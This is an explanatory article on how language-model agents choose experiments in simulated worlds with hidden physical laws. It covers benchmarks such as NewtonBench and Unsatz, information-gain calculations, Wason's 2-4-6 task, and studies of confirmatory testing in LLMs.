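# How language-model agents go wrong when choosing experiments in worlds with hidden laws

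## Simulated worlds with hidden laws and the work of an experimenter

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn such a model into an *agent* by wrapping it in a *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that let it act in steps. The model writes a request, and the code carries it out and returns the result as text. Research groups increasingly build agents to do science, which includes deciding which experiment to run next.

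It is hard to judge how well an agent experiments in a real laboratory. If it reports a wrong law, the error may go unnoticed for years, and if it reports nothing, there may have been nothing to find. Several groups have therefore built *hidden-law worlds*, simulated systems whose governing rule the evaluator knows and withholds from the agent. The agent runs experiments in the simulator and must then state the rule.

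In Newton's law of gravity, the attraction between two bodies is G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built a world in which the exponent on the distance is 1.5 instead of 2. The agent sets two masses and a distance, is given the resulting force, and repeats this until it is ready to write down a formula.

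### Why researchers build them

Simulated worlds are useful because the evaluator knows the true law. The evaluator can therefore mark the agent's final law right or wrong, and can also work out what the true law predicts for any experiment the agent ran or could have run.

Simulated worlds also prevent the agent from simply remembering the answer. Language models know a great deal of textbook science. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) note that the best models now answer over 90% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, but that this score reflects what a model has learned about known science rather than what it can discover. An altered law of gravity appears in no textbook. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) go further and generate each world from a private random seed. In twelve of their twenty subject areas, they also reject any candidate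 whose equations match one of 300 named laws. Such matches are rare. In two of the generators they checked, about one candidate in 20,000 was a named law.

Altering a textbook law gives only partial protection, because an agent that recalls the original formula can try small changes to it. Wiemann and colleagues make roughly this complaint about NewtonBench, where the altered laws keep a familiar set of variables and a familiar kind of formula.

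The simulator also records every setting the agent chose and every number it received, along with its rejected hypotheses and often its stated reasons. A human scientist's notebook is rarely this complete. By comparing the record with the answer key, an evaluator can see at which step an investigation went wrong.

Simulated worlds sacrifice realism. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their own systems are small, that people designed the unusual physics, and that the instruments have no faults apart from a little random noise. Success in such a world is therefore weak evidence that an agent would succeed in a laboratory. Failure is stronger evidence that it would struggle there, since a laboratory is messier in nearly every respect.

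### The experimenter's loop

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, give notation for the task that fits most of these worlds. The hidden mechanism is f*. An *experiment* x is one setting of the conditions, and running it returns a measurement y, possibly with noise. A hypothesis h is a program that predicts the outcome of any experiment. The agent has a *budget* B, which limits the number, cost or rounds of its experiments. At the end, it submits one hypothesis ĥ, and the evaluator computes an error δ(ĥ, f*). The agent should make that error small, but it never sees f*, so it can only check ĥ against the measurements it chose to make.

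In the altered gravity world the work might go like this.

1. Form hypotheses. The agent writes down some candidates: Newton's own law, the same law with a different exponent, perhaps a law in which only one of the masses counts. (NewtonBench does contain a world where the second mass has no effect at all.)
2. Choose an experiment. Doubling the second mass and leaving everything else alone separates laws that contain m₂ from laws that do not. An agent that never varies m₂ cannot find out.
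3. Read the result. With both masses fixed, moving the bodies from distance 1 to distance 4 cuts the force by a factor of 8. Newton's law predicts a factor of 16. Both numbers are easy to get, but the agent has to compare them.
4. Revise. Since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8, an exponent of 1.5 fits. One ratio is thin evidence for an exponent, so the agent goes back to step 2 and tries other distances.
5. Stop. No signal marks the point at which the data suffice. The budget may run out, but more often the agent has to decide for itself.
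6. Submit. The agent commits to one law, and the evaluator scores it.

Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, describe the middle of this loop as a decision about which observation to obtain next, coupled with a decision about which explanation to keep afterwards. The coupling makes failures hard to diagnose, because a poor explanation tends to lead the agent to choose uninformative measurements, which then give it little reason to drop that explanation.

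### Four collections of worlds

Researchers have published four large collections of hidden-law worlds since October 2025. They differ mainly in how much the agent knows at the start.

The agent knows the most in NewtonBench. Zheng and colleagues took twelve textbook laws, from gravitation to heat transfer, and altered each by changing operators or numbers in its formula. One or two changes make an easy law, one or two more make a medium one, and another one or two make a hard one. Gravitation, for instance, goes from m₁m₂/r² to m₁m₂/r^1.5 (easy), then (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 (medium), then (m₁+m₂)²/r^1.5 (hard). Each of the 108 resulting laws appears alone, in a simple system and in a complex system, which makes 324 tasks.

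In the systems, the agent has to infer the law from indirect measurements. In the simple system for the speed of sound, for example, it sets the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, and it receives the time that an echo takes to return. The prompt includes the principle that links echo time to speed, and the agent has to work backwards to the law for the speed itself. It has ten rounds with at most 20 measurements in each. A language-model judge then decides whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. The *symbolic accuracy* is the share of tasks in which the judge finds the two equivalent. The judge agreed with human labels on 98.3% of 120 pairs of formulas, so this part of the scoring seems reliable. A second measure is how far the formula's predictions are from the true values, on a logarithmic scale.

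DiscoverPhysics gives the agent no familiar formula to start from. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds of moving particles, in which the force between two particles can depend on their distance, several kinds of charge and the time. Some worlds contain invisible particles, comparable to dark matter, that exert forces on the visible ones. In one world, the force periodically changes sign. For each round of experiments, the agent submits a list of test particles with starting positions, velocities, charges and measurement times, and the simulator returns their positions at those times. The agent can also propose a law and have a tool fit its free parameters to the data so far. After at most 16 rounds, it submits a Python function that moves particles according to its law, and a short plain-language explanation.

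A world counts as passed only if the agent's predictions and explanation both meet a threshold. The squared error of the predicted paths on *held-out tests*, experiments the agent never saw, must stay below a tenth of the natural variance of those paths. A language-model judge must also give the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a human-written rubric. Wiemann and colleagues concede that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that relying on a single judge model is a weakness. As a control, they added a second mode in which the simulator picks the starting conditions at random and the agent only interprets the results, so any difference between the modes comes from the agent's choice of experiments.

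In Unsatz, the agent does not know how many variables the law has. One of its worlds is an ecological tank with two measured populations and an adjustable nutrient feed. The tank also has two hidden resources, each of which feeds one population and is depleted by the other. These resources are *latent states*, variables that affect the system but that no instrument reads directly. The agent's prompt mentions none of this. It lists the instruments, some of which may carry only noise or a copy of another signal, and gives a budget of 243 units.

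Ji and colleagues charge the agent for every experiment. A world that changes over time offers up to seven types. The agent can buy a standard run, a run from a starting point of its choice, or a run with a changed input. It can also give one variable a sudden push, or hold one variable fixed to see how the others respond without it. A "probe" covers a wider range of starting points and lasts up to three times as long as a standard run, and an "assay" reveals the value of one latent state at one moment. Ji and colleagues set the budget by finding the cheapest set of experiments from which a procedure that already knows the true law can recover its coefficients. They multiply that cost by a number between 2.5 and 4, which leaves the agent enough to recover from one mistake, perhaps two.

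The agent writes its law as a small program, and a fitter that comes with the worlds estimates the coefficients. All agents use the same fitter, and none can run its own code. This is meant to separate the *structure* of a law (its variables and how they act on one another) from its fitted numbers, so that poor curve fitting is not mistaken for a failure of discovery. The score depends only on predictions in up to three groups of held-out tests: conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions, and much longer runs. Within each group, the evaluator divides the prediction error by the natural spread of the signal and takes the average. The score E is the highest of the group averages, and a world without built-in randomness counts as solved when E is below 0.1. Of the 230 submitted programs that passed, 224 differ from the true program in their terms, so a scorer that compared formulas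 might have failed many of them.

In LongChang (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*), the agent is placed in a simulated room with some balls and boxes. Its instructions are only to explore freely and report what it learns, and they don't mention that the physics may be odd. One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, as a control, and each of the other 14 changes one law. In one scene, heavier objects fall more slowly, so that a ball four times as heavy accelerates half as fast. In another, a red ball drifts north, except during the ten seconds after any object has been pushed or thrown.

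The agent has up to 100 turns. On each turn, it writes a note on what it saw and the reason for its next action, then pushes, throws, holds, moves or releases an object, or waits. It can also design tools, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform, which the simulator installs in the room if they pass a review. A discovery counts only if a judge model finds both that the reported law is correct and complete, including its conditions, and that the experiments on record support everything the report claims.

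| Collection | What is hidden | One experiment | Budget | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench (324 tasks) | An altered textbook formula, alone or inside a larger system | Set the inputs, receive the output | 10 rounds of up to 20 measurements | Judge model compares formulas; prediction error |
| DiscoverPhysics (22 worlds) | An unusual force law, sometimes with invisible particles | Release test particles, receive their paths | Up to 16 rounds | Held-out paths and a judged explanation; both must pass |
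| Unsatz (80 worlds) | The whole structure, including the number of latent states | Buy one of up to seven types of run | Priced, 2.5 to 4 times a sufficient set | Held-out tests only; usually solved if E < 0.1 |
| LongChang (15 scenes) | One altered law, and the fact that anything is altered | Handle objects or build a tool, then observe | Up to 100 turns | Judge model checks correctness and experimental support |

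### How agents score

The newest figures, dated 24 November 2026, come from Yu and colleagues, who ran three of the lighter current models on NewtonBench with a plain scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Muse-Glimmer-30B reached a symbolic accuracy of 66.5%, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 46.6% and Gemini-3.7-Flash 37.7%. They then ran the same models with EpiCompass, a scaffold they developed that keeps an explicit record of each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. With the same experimental limits, the scores rose to 72.1%, 60.9% and 53.0%. Scores therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and changing the scaffold alone can make a difference of 15 points. On DiscoverPhysics, EpiCompass doubled the share of worlds that Gemini-3.7-Flash passed at least once in three attempts, from 18.2% to 36.4%. Those percentages are consistent with a run on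 the eleven worlds that Wiemann and colleagues have made public, which would mean an increase from two worlds to four.

Also in November 2026, Ji and colleagues reported that GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 Unsatz worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved between 17 and 24 each. In total, 54 of the worlds were solved by at least one of the nine models. Ji and colleagues had checked that an investigator who finds the true structure can solve every world within its budget.

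LongChang reported much worse results in October 2026. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in altered scenes (16.7%), and the other eleven models made none. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, its rate rose to 28.6%.

The older results come from older models. In May 2026 Wiemann and colleagues found that claude-opus-4-7 passed 26.4% of the DiscoverPhysics worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts, compared with 21.7% and 36.4% for gpt-5.5. In December 2025 Zheng and colleagues measured symbolic accuracy on NewtonBench at 75.9% for GPT-5, 65.4% for Gemini-2.5-pro, and 5.8% for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers. GPT-5 fell to 40.3% on the hard laws in complex systems. Its overall score is still higher than those of the lighter models of late 2026, and a current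 flagship would probably do better.

Scores from different collections can't be compared directly. GPT 6 Astra solves 60% of the Unsatz worlds but makes discoveries in a sixth of its LongChang runs. In LongChang, the agent has to notice that there is a question and then satisfy a judge about both its answer and its evidence, so the lower score doesn't show that balls in a room are harder to understand than an ecosystem.

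### What an experiment is worth

Some experiments teach more than others, and information theory supplies a way to say how much more. Suppose an agent holds several hypotheses and gives each a probability p. The *entropy* of that set of beliefs is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measured in bits. It is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and it is 2 bits when four hypotheses are equally likely. A result changes the probabilities and so changes the entropy. The agent does not know the result in advance, but its hypotheses imply how likely each result is, so it can average over them. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the entropy of the hypotheses now, minus the expected entropy after the result:

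EIG(x) = H(before) − average of H(after x).

For example, an agent might have four equally likely candidate force laws: 1/r, 1/r², 1/r³ and exp(−(r−1))/r. The last is a *screened* force, which falls off much faster than 1/r at long range. All four equal 1 at distance 1. The agent can measure the force at any one distance, and its instrument can distinguish readings that differ by at least 0.02.

| Distance | 1/r | 1/r² | 1/r³ | exp(−(r−1))/r | Expected gain |
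|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.184 | 2 bits |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.81 bits |

At distance 1 all four laws predict a reading of 1, so an experiment there can't rule any of them out. At distance 2 the predictions are at least 0.059 apart, which the instrument can easily resolve, so the reading will match only one law. The entropy over the laws then drops from 2 bits to zero.

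Measuring farther out does not help. At distance 10 the instrument can distinguish 1/r from the other three laws, whose readings all look like zero. Three times in four the agent is left with three equally likely laws, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, about 0.81 bits. A less precise instrument would also reduce the gain. If it could only separate readings at least 0.06 apart, it could not tell 1/r³ from the screened force at distance 2, and the expected gain there would fall to 1.5 bits.

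The example is simpler than a real investigation because it assumes that the agent already knows the strength of the force at distance 1. If the agent did not know this, a single reading at distance 2 could not identify the law, because each of the four laws could match that reading with a suitable coefficient. A measurement at distance 1 would then be useful.

The calculation also covers only the hypotheses on the list. If the true law is 1/r^1.5, as in the altered gravity world, the reading at distance 2 is about 0.354, which fits none of the four. Finding out that all four are wrong is probably the most valuable thing the agent could learn, but the formula doesn't count it because it assigns that outcome a probability of zero.

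In practice, nobody has a complete list of a language model's hypotheses or the exact probabilities it assigns to them. Mandve and Fernando use a rougher substitute. The model proposes up to five laws, and a separate program computes what each predicts at 2,048 candidate settings. In two versions of the method, the program then favours the settings where the predictions disagree most. They state that these disagreement scores are heuristics and do not estimate information gain. In the four-law example, though, the heuristic and the exact calculation both rule out distance 1.

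### Five ways to go wrong

The loop can fail at any step, and five failures recur among language-model agents. An agent may test only cases that its current hypothesis says will fit the rule, which keeps it from discovering a broader or different rule. It may use its budget on experiments that repeat what it already knows or for which all its candidate laws predict the same result, like the measurement at distance 1. It may stop while several laws still fit all its measurements. It may prefer a law it knows from training to the one its own data support. It may also keep its hypothesis after a result contradicts it, perhaps by adding an exception for that case.

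A wrong final law does not by itself show which of these occurred. Suppose the true force is 1/r³ and the agent submits 1/r². Perhaps it measured only at distance 1, where the two laws agree. Perhaps it measured at distance 2, read 0.125, and wrote down the inverse square because gravity and electricity both work that way. Or perhaps it settled on the inverse square early and blamed the instrument for the reading. The submission and the score are the same in all three cases. Yu and colleagues also found runs in which the agent had a sound idea but copied its formula out wrongly, which better experiments would not have prevented. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the record of the run, and sometimes a check that is possible only when the true law is known. For example, Ji and colleagues fit the true law to the experiments that a failed agent had run, to see whether those data would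 have been enough.

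## Experiments that can only confirm the current hypothesis

Once an agent has a hypothesis, it usually picks its next experiment with that hypothesis in mind. If it tries only cases that the hypothesis predicts will fit the rule, it can get a long run of successes and still be wrong. Psychologists found this habit in people long before anyone tested language models for it, and the language-model studies use the psychologists' task.

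### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, and asked them to find it by writing down other triples. The students gave a reason for each triple, and the experimenter said whether it conformed. Students who felt highly confident could announce a rule, and if it was wrong they continued, for up to 45 minutes in total. The true rule was that the numbers increase.

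Most students first thought of a narrower rule. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four conformed, and she announced that each number is two more than the last. Her triples fitted both that rule and the true one. A 25-year-old also began with even numbers, but then tried 2-6-10 to see if the steps had to be equal to two, 6-4-2 to see if the order mattered, and 1-17-23 to see if the numbers had to be even. After nine triples she announced the right rule.

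Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. In the end, 21 found the correct rule.

Wason compared the two groups by counting how many triples were compatible with the reasons a student had given and how many were not. A *compatible test* is an experiment on a case that the current hypothesis predicts will fit the rule, and an *incompatible test* is one on a case that it predicts will not. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had not tried a single incompatible triple. The 22 also tried fewer triples, 3.7 on average against 8.0 for the six, so the groups differed in patience as well as in the kind of test they chose.

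### What each triple is worth

Expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty, shows what the 19-year-old was missing. Suppose an agent has seen 2-4-6 and considers four rules equally likely, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Triple | Ascending evens in steps of 2 | Ascending in steps of 2 | Ascending evens | Any ascending triple | Expected gain |
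|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| 1-3-5 | no | yes | no | yes | 1 bit |
| 1-2-3 | no | no | no | yes | 0.81 bits |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | no | no | 0 bits |

All four rules predict a "yes" for 8-10-12, so the answer can't distinguish between them. For 1-3-5, two rules predict "yes" and two predict "no", so either answer eliminates two. For 1-2-3, one rule disagrees with the other three, so testing it gains 0.81 bits on average, the same as the force measurement at distance 10.

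Now suppose the agent favours the narrowest rule, ascending evens in steps of 2. Any triple that fits this rule also fits the other three rules, so an agent that tests only such triples will always get a "yes" and will learn no more from a hundred tests than from one.

Incompatible tests can be useless as well. The triple 6-4-2 breaks the agent's favoured rule, but it also breaks the other three, and all four predict the "no" that it gets. Wason made this point about the same triple: to eliminate a rule that is too narrow, a triple has to break it and still obey the true rule. (6-4-2 is worthless only for this list. If the true rule were "three even numbers", the triple would get a "yes" and refute all four candidates at once.)

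A good experimenter needs only two triples here. After 1-3-5, the triple 2-4-8 separates whichever pair is left.

### When a compatible test can refute

The same table illustrates the main objection to reading a low ratio as bias, which is that compatible tests can also be informative. Suppose the agent favours "ascending in steps of 2" instead. The test 1-3-5 is then compatible with its hypothesis but still provides a full bit of information. If the true rule requires even numbers, the answer will be "no" when the agent expected "yes".

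Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, built their criticism on cases like this. They pointed out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases that the hypothesis says will not fit, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. In the 2-4-6 task the two coincide, because the true rule is broader than the rules people think of. In general it depends on how the hypothesis and the true rule overlap. For an agent that believes "ascending in steps of 2", the possibilities are these:

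| True rule | The hypothesis is | Compatible test that refutes it | Incompatible test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ascending triple | too narrow | none exists | 1-2-3 |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | 1-3-5 | 4-6-2 |
| Ascending evens in steps of 2 | too broad | 1-3-5 | none exists |
| Ascending in steps of 2 | correct | none exists | none exists |

An agent can't know which row it is in, since that would require knowing the rule. Klayman and Ha showed that it can still make a reasonable bet. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule and h the share that fit the hypothesis. Write z⁺ for the chance that a compatible test refutes the hypothesis and z⁻ for the chance that an incompatible test does. Cases that fit the rule but not the hypothesis make up z⁻(1 − h) of the total, which leaves t − z⁻(1 − h) that fit both. Therefore

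z⁺ = 1 − [t − z⁻(1 − h)] / h.

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that h = t, this reduces to

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t) / t.

When the hypothesis covers as many cases as the rule, and the rule fits fewer than half of all cases, a compatible test is more likely than an incompatible one to refute a wrong hypothesis. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases fit the rule, and the hypothesis also covers 100 cases but gets only 50 of them right. A compatible test refutes it half the time. An incompatible test refutes it only by picking one of the 50 missed cases among the other 900, which happens about once in eighteen tries. Klayman and Ha think most real questions are of this kind, since investigators tend to ask about rare things, such as which people develop schizophrenia.

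Even the true rule in the 2-4-6 task, "any ascending triple", fits only a sixth of all triples. The assumption about size fails because the hypothesis "ascending in steps of 2" covers a tiny fraction of the cases that the true rule covers. Every triple that fits the hypothesis also fits the true rule, so z⁺, the chance that such a triple breaks the true rule, is zero.

The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is thus a fair measure of bias only where hypotheses tend to be too narrow. Where they are too broad, a low ratio is good practice. Even where they are too narrow, 6-4-2 and 1-3-5 count equally towards the ratio. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 study by Tweney and colleagues that illustrates the problem. The study labelled ascending triples "DAX" and all others "MED", so people looked for two rules. They made even fewer incompatible tests than usual, yet solved the task much more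 often, because they tested each rule with triples they expected to fit it.

Many hidden-law worlds return a number, whereas the 2-4-6 task returns only a "yes" or "no". In the altered gravity world, Newton's law predicts a specific force at every distance, so a reading at almost any new distance will contradict it, even if the agent was hoping to confirm it. The 2-4-6 problem recurs when the hypothesized law has a limited scope. An agent that thinks a force acts only on charged particles, and so releases only charged particles, will never learn that the force also acts on uncharged ones.

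### Language models on number rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, April 2026) turned the 2-4-6 task into a test for language models. The model receives a triple that fits a hidden rule, then alternates between stating its best guess at the rule and proposing a new triple, for 45 turns of each. It is told whether each triple fits but gets no feedback on its guesses. The test set has sixteen rules in four groups, and each rule is paired with each of its group's five starting triples, which makes 80 episodes. For example, the starting triple (−9, 55, −71) fits the rules "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", and each is the hidden rule in one of the four episodes that start with this triple.

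An episode counts as a success if any of the guesses is right. This is generous, since the model never has to commit to an answer. To compute the ratio, a second language model translates each guess into a small program that checks whether the next triple fits the guess. One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and found that 197 were right.

Jhaveri and colleagues report on eleven models, counting three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 twice, with and without *thinking mode*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. All eleven made more compatible than incompatible tests, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking mode to 73% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. The test ratios are not directly comparable with the human ones, because the 1960 study compared each reason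 with all the triples that followed it, while Jhaveri and colleagues compare each guess only with the next triple.

Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. The correlation was statistically significant for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, and stronger for reasoning models. However, there are some reasons to interpret it cautiously.

Thinking mode is the most striking case. It raised the success rates of the three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, from 6% to 21%, 23% to 34% and 33% to 41%. Their ratios fell from 0.35 to 0.15, 0.72 to 0.19 and 0.50 to 0.14, so reasoning helped these models find rules even though their testing became more confirmatory. Perhaps they thought of better hypotheses or learned more from each answer. Qwen3-14B without reasoning had the highest ratio of all eleven models but solved less than a third as many episodes as Gemini-2.5-Pro.

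The ratio isn't always higher in the episodes a given model solves, either. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a ratio of 0.85 in the episodes it solved and 0.56 in those it didn't, but the two smaller Qwen3 models with reasoning had slightly lower ratios in the episodes they solved.

Another possible explanation is that successful models simply favor the right rules before running any tests. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of twelve candidate rules and told them all were equally likely. With only four tests per episode, the ratio still correlated modestly with success (a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement).

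The mix of rules also matters, by Klayman and Ha's argument. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that argument and reply that their rules are generally broad, but some are not. One of the sixteen is "exactly two odd numbers". A model that guesses "at least one odd number" can refute its guess with a compatible test such as 1-2-4, so a low ratio in such episodes is not a sign of bias.

### Prompts that change the choice of tests

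Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions on the models that psychologists have found help people with the 2-4-6 task. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick one feature of an example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether that triple fits the rule. *Dual-Goal* is the DAX and MED version, in which the model states a rule for each label at every turn.

One of their illustrations shows the intended effect. The hidden rule is "all even" and the starting triple is 12, −36, −36. With the ordinary prompt, the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal, tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, gets a "yes" both times and keeps its guess. With Dual-Goal, it makes the same first guess but tests 2-4-6. That triple is DAX, meaning it fits the hidden rule, even though its second and third numbers differ. This rules out the guess, and the model moves on to "all even".

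Results for the models with reasoning, with the ratio in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
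| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

Across the two prompts, adding a few sentences raised this group's average success from 42% to 56%. In models without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised average success by about 6 points and Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6, with no significant change in the ratio.

It seems fairly clear that the prompts work for models that reason, but less clear that they work by making the models less confirmatory. QwQ-32B gained 9 points from Think-in-Opposites, though its ratio barely changed. In the check with twelve listed rules, Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model's success rate stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version was too easy for strategy to matter much. Besides asking for incompatible tests, Think-in-Opposites tells the model to change one feature at a time,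 which is sound practice whatever the current hypothesis is and steers the model toward triples like 1-3-5.

Dual-Goal also lowered success in some cases, which the averages don't show. It raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's success rate from 40% to 93% on rules about signs but lowered it from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable.

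### Training the habit into a model

A prompt has to fit the task, and someone has to remember to include it. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to build the behaviour into the models by *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another's output. They collected 72,000 test turns that a model had produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained a model to produce the same turns without the special instructions. The rules in the training episodes differed from those in the test.

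Training Qwen3-32B on its own prompted output raised it from 41% to 64%, slightly above what the prompt had achieved. The same training raised Qwen3-8B from 21% to 35%, a gain just short of statistical significance. Qwen3-8B reached 59% when trained on the larger model's prompted output. But it also reached 44% when trained on the larger model's ordinary output, with no significant change in its ratio, so a good part of the gain to 59% probably comes from copying a stronger model.

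The next experiment tested whether the habit carried over to the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised for children. In this test, some objects, called "blickets", make a machine switch on. The model places objects on the machine, sees whether it starts, and has to work out which objects are blickets and whether starting the machine takes at least one of them, all of them, or exactly one. Qwen3-32B solved 57% of 192 episodes before its training on number rules and 77% after it. Without that training, but with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, it solved 86%. The smaller model barely improved, from 32% to 34%, so the evidence for transfer to a new kind of experiment rests on one model.

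Jhaveri and colleagues also tested models on mathematics problems, telling the model when its answer was wrong and letting it try again up to five times. Training raised the final score of Qwen3-8B from 33% to 60% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and from 30% to 40% on a harder set called BeyondAIME. Qwen3-32B improved by 7 and 2 points on the two sets, which could easily be chance. They interpret the gains as a sign that the model has become more willing to abandon a wrong line of thought. That may be right, but mathematics problems don't involve choosing experiments, and the study did not include a comparison with a model trained on ordinary number-rule transcripts, which might also have learned to use a long conversation better.

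Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones. The study is good evidence that the failure occurs in language models and that instructions can reduce it, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens in current flagship models.

### A game where compatible tests cannot refute

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed *FALSIFYBENCH* to clarify the relation between guess and rule. The benchmark, from June 2026, uses categories of things instead of numbers. The player starts with three examples from a much smaller category inside the hidden one. If the hidden rule is "animal", the examples might be a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates. On each of up to 20 turns, the player either proposes three new items together with its current hypothesis, or guesses the rule. It then learns whether all three items fit the rule, or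 whether the guess is correct.

The three examples push the player toward a hypothesis that is too narrow. If the rule is "animal" but the player believes it is "vertebrate", the game will accept a frog, a trout and an eagle, since every vertebrate is an animal. To make progress, the player has to propose something its hypothesis excludes, such as three insects, which the game would also accept. Three minerals wouldn't help, because the game would reject them under either rule, just as it would reject 6-4-2 under every rule in the earlier list.

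Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 12 models on 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without reasoning, won 41%. Small models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12%.

The share of compatible tests, called positive tests in the paper, was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, this share had a rank correlation of −0.78 with success. In a statistical model fitted to all 1,200 games, going from no compatible tests to only compatible tests divides the odds of winning by about 63. For a typical model, the fitted coefficients imply that the chance of winning falls from 88% to 10%.

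The experiment's design guarantees part of this impressive result. Compatible tests can't refute a hypothesis that lies inside the rule, so a player that makes only compatible tests will usually get stuck. The experiment shows that many models did get stuck this way, on familiar subject matter and with plenty of turns left to try something else.

To see how often the design worked as intended, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini classify the relation between hypothesis and rule at every test. For nearly all models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests. The exception was GPT-5.2-Chat, whose hypotheses more often only partly overlapped the rule. With these classifications, the researchers could also count the tests that refuted a hypothesis, which is a more relevant measure than the ratio. These made up 59% of tests for GPT-OSS-20B, 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18%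 for Llama-4-Maverick. Models with fewer compatible tests refuted their hypotheses more often, with a rank correlation of −0.94.

Refuting hypotheses is not enough to win, though. GPT-OSS-20B refuted more of its hypotheses than GPT-5.2-Chat, but GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games. In lost games, the stronger models tended to drift into the wrong kind of hypothesis, often one about the words themselves, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one hypothesis of the wrong kind in 92% of the games it lost. An agent can correctly test and reject such a hypothesis without getting any closer to a rule like "animal".

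Two features of the study probably inflate the link between compatible tests and failure. First, some rules were much harder than others. Most models won between 0% and 30% of the games in which the rule was "artifact", and those games also had the most compatible tests. The statistical model has no term for the rule, so some of the estimated effect of testing may be due to difficulty. Second, each model served as its own referee, and the referee labelled each test as an attempt to confirm or to falsify. A human annotator checked samples of the referee's answers about items and guesses, and errors there made no clear difference to who won, but apparently nobody checked the test labels this way.

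### Evidence from newer models

Both studies predate the flagship models of late 2026. In each, the strongest models made relatively many incompatible tests, so newer models should do better, but the evidence about them is indirect.

In *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026), agents search for the internal feature of a language model that corresponds to a given concept, and test candidates on texts they write. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly wrote texts to test its leading candidate, and sometimes rejected the candidate as a result. Claude Sonnet 5 seldom tested its leading candidate this way and examined far fewer candidates, about 14 on average compared with 80 for Opus. Evidently, two models of the same generation from one company can differ a lot in this habit. Both models chose the benchmark's reference feature at nearly the same rate, so Opus's extra testing did not noticeably improve its answers,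 although it would give a reader more reason to trust them.

Other recent results suggest that confirmatory testing is only part of the problem. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements on candidates it had already measured, which is a problem of repetition rather than of choosing tests that can only confirm the hypothesis. In Unsatz, where the newest models have been tested, Ji and colleagues found that the experiments were good enough in 268 of 490 failed runs.

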